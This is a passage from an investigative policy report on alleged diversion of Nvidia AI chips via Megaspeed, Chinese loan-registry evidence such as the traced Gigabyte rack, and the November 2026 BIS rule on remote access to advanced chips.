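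When shareholder lists give no further leads, researchers look for indirect signs, such as shared addresses, directors who sit on several boards, and loans. Some of these signs are odd in Megaspeed's case. In April 2026 Swiftdata moved its registered address to a unit where The Straits Times found an interior design firm. Reporters for The New York Times met two employees in the Singapore office who did not know what the company did, and found a tiny shopfront in Malaysia with no engineers. A cloud operator can run machines in rented data centres with a small staff, but billions of dollars' worth of chips normally need at least a few engineers.

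C4ADS traced the ownership through corporate records and described "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware, summarising The New York Times, says more definitely that records led to shell companies run from Shanghai. Nvidia has maintained that Megaspeed's owners and operations are entirely outside China and that it has no Chinese shareholders. These statements don't necessarily conflict, because a company whose only shareholder is Singaporean has no Chinese shareholders, even if somebody in Shanghai gives that shareholder instructions.

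A loan can give a lender influence over a company even if the lender owns no shares in it. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers. (Apex Enterprise Solutions is not Apex Logistics, the freight company from the Taiwanese inquiry.) If Alibaba both lent the money and rented the chips, it took much of the commercial risk of ownership while Speedmatrix held the title. This might explain how a company with $5.7 million bought so much. It does not make Alibaba the parent company or help locate the missing chips.

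### What the inspections and searches found

Officials and Nvidia have checked Megaspeed several times.

| When | Who | Where | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | BIS | Malaysian data centre | Servers and chips still sealed in crates |
| June 2025 | BIS, with local officers | Singapore | Interview with Alice Huang; no published count |
| Before December 2025 | Nvidia, on several visits | Megaspeed's data centres | All chips accounted for, according to Nvidia |
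| 2026, before November | Indonesian police, at the FBI's request | Indonesia | Unused racks and no GPUs, according to one official |

The crates in Malaysia, like the servers in Company-1's warehouse, could have been waiting for re-export or only for a data hall that was running late. If the inspectors had noted the serial numbers on their first visit, a second visit a few weeks later could have shown which explanation was right. Officials later raised concerns with their Malaysian and Singaporean counterparts, according to Tom's Hardware.

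The Indonesian search could be more damaging, depending on which premises the police searched. Soeriaatmadja's source, a senior government official who spoke anonymously, described server racks that nobody appeared to have unpacked or used. A company that had installed chips there would have needed these metal frames to hold its servers. But the location of the search is not entirely clear. Soeriaatmadja describes a search of the subsidiary's office, which is in another company's suite on the fifth floor of a Jakarta building, and also asked police about a search at the Cikarang data centre. The absence of GPUs would mean very little in an office but much more in the data centre.

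The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware probably went to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it continued to China, possibly by private jet. It is hard to believe that private jets carried all 50,000 chips in the gap. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 6,250 servers needed to hold that many chips would weigh more than 800 tonnes. A large business jet can carry perhaps two or three tonnes, so moving them all would take around 300 flights. Smugglers could have flown out smaller batches, or chips removed from their servers, and flight and cargo records might show whether they did.

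The first part also fits poorly with other accounts, which put Megaspeed's main data centres in Malaysia. If it is true, many of the chips may have entered Malaysia before going to Indonesia, and the customs total of 136,000 could count them twice. The gap would then be smaller, but the official's account would make the remaining chips look more suspicious. The police have not confirmed any part of that account.

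The US inquiry has run the longest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The request covered indirect as well as direct sales, which matters because many of the chips came through Aivres. The Justice Department took over after the June visit and is conducting a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed it is examining whether Megaspeed broke local laws, but has not said which ones. Malaysia has promised only to monitor the company's compliance. In November 2026 its trade ministry added that it was working with Singapore and the United States to strengthen safeguards against smuggling.

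### The blacklist and the promised audit

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, the four subsidiaries and Alibaba's Apex Enterprise Solutions to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the licence requirement covers everything under US export rules, from chips to spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

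A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments chose the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting chips. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. The list places the subsidiary PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company and Soeriaatmadja found the local arm in Jakarta. Anyone who screens customers by country as well as name could miss the subsidiary.

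The blacklisting makes it harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips, but may also make its existing ones harder to trace. Nvidia cannot freely send parts for a faulty machine, so it will receive fewer support requests with serial numbers in them. Landlords like DayOne will stop hosting Megaspeed, and their meter readings will end. BIS also advises American companies that any dealing with a listed firm is a red flag. This is reasonable if the aim is to stop further sales, but investigators should copy the old records before the companies that hold them cut ties with Megaspeed.

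Megaspeed had announced its own check eleven days earlier. In a statement signed by Tan as chairman and chief executive, it said that a US law firm would inventory all its chips and independently verify how it complies with export controls. Liang reports that Tan's whereabouts are unclear and that the company did not respond to questions about the blacklisting.

An inventory by a law firm that Megaspeed pays could still be convincing if the lawyers drew their sample from the sellers' records of serial numbers, as Super Micro's auditors could have done at Company-1. Each number appears only once in those records, so this would also remove the double counting.

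If 50,000 of 136,000 are missing, about 37 per cent, then seven random picks have a better than 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. To estimate how many are missing, the lawyers need a larger sample. With 400 serial numbers they should expect about 147 failures, and the margin of error would be a little under 5 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.047, or about 6,400 chips out of 136,000

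So a few days' work could establish whether the gap is nearer to 50,000 chips or to zero, if Megaspeed had to show the lawyers each chip promptly and they read its identity electronically. The lawyers would also have to publish the result. A client normally decides whether anyone else sees its lawyers' findings, and Megaspeed has not committed to releasing them in full.

### What Nvidia said

When Bloomberg published its investigation in December 2025, Nvidia replied that it had visited Megaspeed's data centres several times, found all the chips accounted for and seen no evidence of diversion. Whether this contradicts the import records depends on which list of chips Nvidia used. If its staff found every chip that Megaspeed claimed to have at a site, they could truthfully report that nothing was missing there without learning anything about chips that Megaspeed hadn't listed.

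Nvidia also knew more than its reply suggested. It had put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department's request for records and six months before that reply. Nvidia did not mention the ban when it vouched for Megaspeed. Its decision to stop selling to its largest customer in Southeast Asia strongly suggests that it was not satisfied with its inspections. The ban does not prove that Nvidia had found any diversion, because a seller can refuse a customer on suspicion alone. The Justice and Commerce departments disclosed the ban on 16 November 2026.

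Jensen Huang's written evidence to Congress about Megaspeed changed within two days that December. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares the statements. On 1 December, Huang told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In his Senate statement for 3 December, he wrote instead: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The new wording describes only what Huang believed, not what Megaspeed did, so proof of diversion would not make it false. He also dropped an assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws, although he maintained at the hearing that it had (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

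NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang, in his spoken answers, publicly accepted for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he had learned of the US investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of the chips in its data centres.

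That last answer undermines the earlier assurance that the chips were "all accounted for". If Megaspeed kept Nvidia away from some chips, the assurance can have covered only those that Nvidia's staff were allowed to see. Megaspeed may have had an honest reason, since a tenant such as Alibaba might not want Nvidia near its work. The chips it held back were at least at the site, so they could be part of the gap without being in China. Huang did not say how many there were or when Nvidia learned about them.

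In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed when Nvidia inspected it. Outsiders therefore have less reason to rely on Nvidia's inspections than if a third party had done them. US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information.

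Nvidia has since reorganised its compliance work. On 17 November its board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. On 30 November the company announced a wider programme, with a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia has also created the post of vice president of global intelligence and is expanding Fleet Intelligence, software it introduced in 2025 and now presents as a way to detect smuggling.

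The compliance officer's access to the board is probably the most useful of these changes. At Super Micro, compliance staff allegedly had to resist pressure from a co-founder, and staff at Nvidia might have found it equally awkward to question a customer their chief executive knew personally. But the measures Huang described to the Senate do not include a contractual right to see every chip a customer has bought. Without one, Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that turns its inspectors away, as it did with Megaspeed, but it cannot make that company show where the chips it has already bought are.

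## Shanghai: tracing a rack back to its sale by serial number

Megaspeed's import records show how many chips reached Southeast Asia but not where they are now. In November 2026 reporters worked backward from machines already in China. They searched Chinese loan records for AI servers and found one rack whose serial number matched a sale to a Malaysian company a year earlier.

### Why Chinese lenders register servers

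A company that borrows against its servers normally keeps using them. An outsider looking at the machines can't tell that a bank has a claim on them, so a dishonest owner could sell them or pledge them to a second bank. In 2014 banks found that a metals trader at the Chinese port of Qingdao had apparently pledged the same stocks of metal several times.

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, gives lenders a strong reason to register their claims on goods. A lender that hasn't registered generally cannot enforce its claim against someone who acquired the goods in good faith, and if two lenders have registered, the one that registered first is paid first. Leasing companies register too, because they own machines that sit in somebody else's data centre. Lenders and leasing companies use the same online system, run by the central bank's credit reference centre.

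An entry names the lender and the borrower, gives the length of the loan and describes the equipment. The description can be as general as "128 servers", or it can list models, locations and serial numbers. A careful lender prefers the detailed list, because a bank seizing 128 servers from a hall of 1,000 has to show which ones are its own. The centre does not check whether the description is true. Users search mainly by the borrower's name, so reporters tend to find the servers of companies they already suspect.

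Borrowers have little reason to disguise restricted chips in these records. Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade, and a company that called its servers "adapters", as the New York shipping company in the Houston case did, would get a much smaller loan. But a borrower, unlike a smuggler filling in a customs form, might exaggerate what it owns.

### The $270 million of equipment

Reuters examined dozens of registry filings by companies linked to the family and associates of Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed. The Korea Times published the findings in *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). The filings list up to 764 AI servers and modules, valued at $270 million, and another $31 million of networking equipment. Much of the hardware was at the Yangtze River Delta AI supercomputing centre in Shanghai.

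| Filing | Equipment | Sum | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leases to Century Litong, May to December 2024 | Up to 512 servers | Declared value of 1.42 billion yuan ($200 million) | Shanghai centre, in four of the five |
| Pledge by Wuhu Century Longteng, April 2026 | 252 computing modules | $70 million loan | Not given |
| Separate inventory | More than 10,000 network cards and 730 data processing units | Part or all of the $31 million | Shanghai centre |

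The leases and the pledge add up to exactly 764 machines and $270 million. The $270 million therefore seems to combine the declared value of some equipment with the amount lent against the rest. Banks usually lend less than the collateral is worth, so the modules may be worth more than $70 million.

But some servers may appear twice. One filing describes 128 servers at up to $450,000 each, or up to $57.6 million in total. Another describes 128 servers worth $57 million, which an arm of AVIC, a Chinese state-backed aviation and defence group, financed and leased to Century Litong. These could be two equal batches, or one batch that changed lenders. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) points out that the values show what the financing covered, not necessarily new or separate purchases.

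Reuters cautioned that the records do not establish that the servers contained chips barred from export to China, or when or how the equipment entered the country. The date of a lease does not reliably indicate the date of import, because a company can sell servers it has owned for years to a leasing firm and rent them back.

The number of network cards suggests that the site had more servers than the leases cover. The cards are Nvidia ConnectX-7s, and AI servers commonly have one for each AI chip, so 10,000 cards would equip about 1,250 eight-chip servers, more than twice the 512 on the leases. Some cards may be spares, and others may connect servers with Chinese chips, but the inventory still gives reporters a reason to search for other companies with equipment at the same address.

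### What 989 petaflops can identify

One of the filings states that its 128 servers hold eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, with a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs". A petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. Dividing the total by the number of chips gives a figure to compare with the manufacturers' data sheets:

989 petaflops ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.966 petaflops, or 966 teraflops a chip

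Data sheets give several speeds for each chip, depending on the precision of the numbers it works with. The usual one for AI training is 16-bit:

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit teraflops | Total for 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 152 petaflops |
| A100, A800 | 312 | 319 petaflops |
| H100, H800, H200 | 989 | 1,013 petaflops |
| B200 | About 2,250 | About 2,300 petaflops |

Only the third row is close, and a clerical error probably explains the small difference. The 1,024 chips have a combined 1,012,736 teraflops. A clerk may have converted this to petaflops by dividing by 1,024 instead of 1,000, as people often do with computer memory, which gives exactly 989. Or the clerk may have copied 989 from the data sheet and written the wrong unit. Either way, the number came from one of the three chips in that row.

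The figure of 989 petaflops can't show which chip the 128 servers hold. Nvidia made the H800 for China, with the same 16-bit speed as the H100 but slower links between chips, and sold it there lawfully until the US tightened its rules in autumn 2023. The servers could hold smuggled H100s or legally imported H800s. Their price doesn't identify the chip either, because H800 servers also became scarce and expensive in China. Link speed would distinguish the H100 from the H800, and memory size would identify the H200, but a model name or serial number would be simpler. Nobody measured the 989 petaflops, so the figure's reliability depends on the person who wrote it down.

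### The rack from Gigabyte

*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) recounts how Bloomberg found a filing with both a model name and a serial number. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, to secure a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The serial number appeared in documents from November 2026. Bloomberg's reporters entered it in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack.

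The rack's model matters as much as its serial number, because exporters have always needed a US licence to send Blackwell chips to China. The rack therefore can't be old stock from before the controls.

Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. Three days later it announced that the serial numbers matched shipments made in late 2025 to a Malaysian customer, which it still did not name, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters report. The company said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it did not know how it got there. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), an AFP report, however, says that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the two racks were the same.

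| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabyte built the rack | Warranty database | Documented |
| Gigabyte shipped it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 | Gigabyte's statement about its own records | Stated by the seller; no invoice published |
| Somebody took it from that customer to China | None | Missing |
| Shanghai Shuoyao acquired it | The pledge, since a borrower should own its collateral | Inferred |
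| It stood in the Shanghai data centre by November 2026 | Loan filing | Documented, but no reported inspection |
| Somebody used its chips | None | Unknown |

The missing link covers about a year, and investigators could work on it from both sides. In Malaysia, they could ask the customer for its delivery receipt and any resale contract, and check whether anyone had applied for the export permit required since July 2025. In Shanghai, the bank presumably asked Shuoyao to prove that it owned the rack, so the bank's file may contain an invoice from Shuoyao's supplier, but US investigators would find it very hard to get.

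There may also be an export licence, which EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports but the other accounts don't mention. US rules did not then require a licence for a genuine sale to Malaysia, so it was perhaps Taiwanese. If it exists, the application should name the buyer and the declared use.

The $14 million loan looks too large to have been secured by one rack. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 a chip, the 72 chips would be worth $2.4 million. Even at double that price, the rack would cover only about a third of the loan. Shuoyao probably pledged other collateral too, possibly including more racks. Stan describes only one rack, but AsiaOne and EconoTimes both refer to Gigabyte's equipment in the plural.

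A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, and 32 H200 servers. In late 2025 it borrowed 90 million yuan, about $13 million, from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Thirty-two servers at $400,000 each would come to $12.8 million, so in this case the loan roughly matches the price of the H200 servers. Exports of H200s to China also needed a licence at that time.

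None of this identifies the Malaysian customer. Shipping records show that a Gigabyte unit supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026, but Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The customer could be connected to Megaspeed, but it could equally be an unrelated reseller or a company that sold the rack to another Malaysian firm in good faith.

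Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and tells them not to rent out computing power to Chinese-backed companies, which was stricter than US law at the time. Even so, it believes it sent the same customer further, smaller shipments after the rack. Gigabyte learned from journalists a year after the sale that something had gone wrong. When it spoke to the press, neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) rightly notes that serial numbers often help only after the fact.

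The rack's serial number also identifies only the cabinet, which is less than most reports suggest. The 72 chips sit in 18 removable trays, and an owner could have moved some of them elsewhere before or after pledging the rack. Someone could also have copied the number from a machine that never left Malaysia, much as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly presented replicas as real servers. A bank lending $14 million would probably look at its collateral, so it seems unlikely that the rack was made up. To prove the case in court, an official would still need someone to read the serial numbers on the chips themselves.

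### Procurement notices

Researchers can also work back from the end user, using the tender and award notices of Chinese public institutions. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It finds that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), which is fewer chips than the one Shanghai rack holds.

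The true number is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS again counted only chips named in the documents, and buyers often include a few chips in large orders for many other products. But some of the 56 may not have arrived, since the examples include Shanghai Maritime University's unawarded tender.

One contract award notice shows that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s to improve a platform for managing communications. The supplier was Unigroup Guoxin, which was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. Investigators therefore know the end user and the last seller, but not where Unigroup Guoxin got the chips. With a serial number, they could also trace the chips starting from Nvidia, but buyers have little reason to include one in a notice.

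Nvidia sold the A100 freely in China until 2022, so these four could have been in a Chinese warehouse for years. In April 2024, Reuters found that Chinese organisations had bought restricted chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro servers, but it likewise could not establish whether the resellers had acquired them before the rules tightened.

Models released after the controls are better evidence, because no reseller could have stocked them beforehand. WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2025, when US rules already covered cards that powerful. 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* describes another Reuters finding, that four universities bought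 Super Micro servers with restricted chips in 2025 and 2026. Super Micro could look up the first buyers if it had the servers' serial numbers.

A search for Nvidia's product names misses some purchases. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen. The records involved 374 companies, and American chips were frequently disguised inside servers described as "domestic". Technical requirements can sometimes reveal such a chip. The H200 has an unusual amount of memory, 141 gigabytes, so a notice that specifies exactly that amount is probably for an H200, whatever name it uses for the chip. A notice that specifies at least 141 gigabytes is weaker evidence, because Huawei has announced a Chinese chip with 144 gigabytes, the Ascend 950, according to the website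 Live in the Future.

### A shared register of serial numbers

Gigabyte could trace the rack only as far as its own customer because nobody had to tell it about a resale. A shared register would also record later owners. The server maker would enter the serial number of every chip and server with the first buyer's name, and each owner would have to add the next owner's name before handing the machine over. The notices to BIS that Grunewald and Fist proposed would supply most of these entries if they had to include serial numbers.

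A company that planned to send a rack to Shanghai would not register the sale, but the register would still list it as the owner, and officials could ask it to produce the rack. At present, such a company can claim that it sold the rack to a firm that has since closed, and investigators have to disprove it. With a register, the law could hold the listed owner responsible for the rack until it recorded a sale. Manufacturers could also check the owner's name when someone requested a repair, which might expose a diversion months before a journalist did.

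Nvidia could keep the register most easily because it already knows the serial numbers and the first buyers, but it profits from the sales that the register would be used to police. BIS has legal authority over US-controlled chips, but companies and governments in Asia may not want to give a US agency a list of every AI server they own. An international body might be more acceptable. Aviation already has an international registry in Ireland, set up under a 2001 treaty, that records claims on aircraft and engines by manufacturer's serial number and that anyone can search.

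Airlines and banks use the aircraft registry, and Chinese lenders use their own registry, because a lender that fails to register may lose its collateral to one that did. A chip register designed only to catch smugglers would offer owners no such benefit. Chip makers could give owners a reason to register by refusing repairs and software updates to those who don't, or lenders could require registration before accepting servers as collateral. Chinese lenders would have no reason to take part if registration exposed their own borrowers.

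Replacement parts would make false reports hard to spot. If the register covered a million chips and owners replaced 3 per cent of them a year, a smuggler could report 500 working chips as broken and scrapped among 30,000 honest changes. Manufacturers could require owners to return broken chips before removing them from the register, but some owners destroy failed hardware to protect their data. Registering whole racks would mean fewer entries, but any chip taken out of its rack would no longer be tracked.

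Another difficulty is that cloud companies would object to a public register, because competitors could use it to count their chips. A confidential register would satisfy them but would not have helped Bloomberg's reporters, who relied on two sources open to outsiders, the loan filings and the warranty database. Those sources may become less useful, because Chinese borrowers now know that reporters look for serial numbers, and their lenders can describe future racks in more general terms.

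Even a complete and accurate register would not always show who uses the chips. A Malaysian company could buy a rack, sell it to a second Malaysian company and record the sale correctly. The second company could then keep the rack in Johor for years while renting all 72 chips to a customer in China.

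## The US rule of November 2026: known location, unknown user

The rack in Johor could be at the exact location listed in its papers, and pass every test that could have exposed the alleged replicas at Company-1's warehouse, while engineers in Shenzhen use all 72 chips over a network. US rules permitted much of this kind of remote rental until November 2026, so sellers had little reason to find out who was using the chips.

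The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement in November 2025. The seller was Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia and sold 32 GB200 racks for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat reportedly found a customer before buying them. The customer was INF Tech, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes as a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health.

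The reported figures are consistent. At 72 chips each, 32 racks hold 2,304 chips, so $100 million is about $43,000 a chip. The racks would draw about 3.8 megawatts at full load, which an electricity supplier could confirm. Tom's Hardware and Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025) place the chips in a Jakarta data centre, which Fudzilla locates between a school and expensive flats. PC Gamer instead writes that the chips went to China.

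Lawyers called the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware. The US government had blacklisted Inspur, which owns a third of Aivres's parent company, but not Aivres itself. Indosat is Indonesian, and INF Tech used the chips without receiving any. Alibaba's rentals from Megaspeed also relied on the distinction between using chips and receiving them. A location check on any of the 2,304 chips would have correctly placed it in Jakarta but would not have revealed the user in Shanghai.

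### Owning and renting before the rule

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law applied to hardware, software and technology that moved from one place to another, and a customer who sent data to a computer abroad and got results back had received none of these.

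The licence requirement of November 2023 covered hardware purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a single H100, but could generally rent 10,000 of them from a nearby cloud operator without one.

For about a year it was unclear whether even the ownership requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, had moved it to a different part of the regulations, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and some companies could have concluded that the older ownership requirement no longer applied either. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still in force, according to Crowell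 & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using the chips they had, until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define the term. An operator that had misread the rules in good faith could probably rely on this allowance, but it was unclear how thoroughly it had to have checked its customers to count as acting in good faith.

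BIS had already required such checks for some chip sales to China. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for these sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips up to about the H200's performance. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), one condition was that somebody check the customers who would use the chips remotely. For ten months, a licensed buyer in China therefore had to check remote users when a Malaysian cloud operator did not.

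### The two licence requirements

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented, and the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds two licence requirements, one based on who will use the chips and the other on where they are going.

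| | By user | By destination |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What needs a licence | Supplying chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there | Sending advanced chips to these countries, or transferring them within one |
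| Does it depend on what the seller knows? | Yes | No |
| Main exemption | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems | Recipients or end users headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there |
| Condition of the exemption | Reporting to BIS | Reporting to BIS |
| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case | Case by case |

The arms-embargoed countries are those in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 that includes China, Iran and North Korea. For this purpose, China includes Hong Kong. The first requirement covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it would apply to INF Tech's arrangement even though the racks are in Jakarta. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes it as a restriction on data centres in the listed countries.

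The user-based licence requirement also applies after a sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later wants to provide significant computing to a Chinese company, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must get a licence first. The requirement still applies if a company builds a US chip into a foreign machine. Many export rules exempt foreign products with only a little American content, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this exemption does not apply here.

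Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster call those assertions "contestable". The dispute may depend on the word "for" in the older requirement, which covers chips sent "for" a company headquartered in China. That could mean only chips the company receives, or it could include racks that an Indonesian firm buys because a Shanghai firm has agreed to rent them.

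A recommender system picks the products or videos that a website shows each user, and BIS does not consider it a comparable security threat. The exemption benefits Chinese retailers and social media companies, which run these systems on a large scale. It also makes the operator responsible for knowing what its tenant computes, because the tenant could switch the same chips to training a language model.

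The exemption for American companies from the destination requirement has a different weakness, which is that a smuggler could buy through an American company. Hao Global and Janford Realtor, the buyers in the Houston and Tampa cases, were both based in the United States. If a smuggler formed an American parent for a Malaysian subsidiary, the seller would have to file a report but not apply for a licence. BIS would then learn of the sale but could no longer refuse it in advance. An American cloud operator in Johor would still be subject to the licence requirement based on the user.

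### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759 chips

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
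|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100, H200 | About 15,800 | 759 | 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Under this requirement, a data centre could provide a Chinese company with up to 94 H100 servers without a licence. INF Tech's 2,304 chips total about 83 million TPP at the B200's rate, roughly seven times the threshold.

TPP measures how fast the chips are, not how long a customer uses them, so a tenant who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon exceeds the threshold and one who rents 752 for a year does not. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so 752 H100s could do the same amount of work in about five months. The leading models of 2026 need far more computation than that. The threshold would slow down a company that wants to train one, but customers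 who stay below it can still train smaller models and run finished ones.

Operators must add up the computing they provide across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor that jointly train one model count as one, but a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of two unconnected sites without taking either over the threshold.

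Descriptions of the rule differ on whether several Chinese tenants count together. Its preamble refers to computing for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to computing for "companies". If the limit applies to each tenant, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, but if it applies to their total, the second tenant would need a licence. An operator planning to serve many small Chinese customers should confirm with BIS which reading applies before buying anything.

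### From a Singapore reseller to a Shenzhen parent

For example, a Singapore reseller might sell 125 servers containing 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian cloud operator, which rents them all to a Malaysian software company whose parent is in Shenzhen. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, so both requirements apply.

Nobody in the chain is American, so the server maker needs a licence to ship to Singapore, and the reseller needs another to send the servers to Malaysia, unless a single licence covers the whole route. An applicant has to tell BIS who is buying.

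The user-based licence requirement depends on when the tenant appears. If the reseller knows at the time of the sale that the chips will serve the Shenzhen group, it needs a licence for that use as well. It can't avoid this requirement by deliberately not asking. If the operator finds the tenant six months later, the operator must apply for a licence before the use changes.

| Who asks whom | Question | What the answer can be checked against |
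|---|---|---|
| Reseller asks operator | Where will the servers run? | Colocation lease, power contract, a visit |
| Reseller asks operator | Where is your ultimate parent? | Company registers, if they name the real owner |
| Reseller asks operator | Who will rent the chips? | Signed contracts; nothing for customers not yet found |
| Operator asks tenant | Where is your ultimate parent? | Company registers and the group's accounts |
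| Operator asks tenant | Will you pass any chips on to others? | Almost nothing outside the tenant's own files |
| Operator asks tenant | Is this only for recommender systems? | The tenant's programs and data, if it shows them |
| Operator checks its own records | How many chips does this group have at our linked sites? | Allocation and billing records |

If everyone is honest, the operator can identify the tenant's parent company in a few minutes. The Malaysian register lists the Shenzhen company as the tenant's shareholder, and the operator either applies for a licence or limits the tenant to 94 servers. But the check is easy to defeat, since a Malaysian citizen could hold the shares on the Shenzhen company's behalf. The rule requires "robust due diligence" on indirect ownership and control, but an operator cannot look up a private agreement. It can ask where the tenant's money comes from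 and who approved the contract, and refuse tenants that won't answer.

The reseller is in the worst position. It has to ask the operator about customers the operator may not have found yet and would rather not name to a supplier that also sells to competitors. The operator might agree to send the names directly to BIS, which would protect its business and give the agency better information than a secondhand assurance. Once the servers are installed, the reseller can't see who logs in.

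### What each company can see of the user

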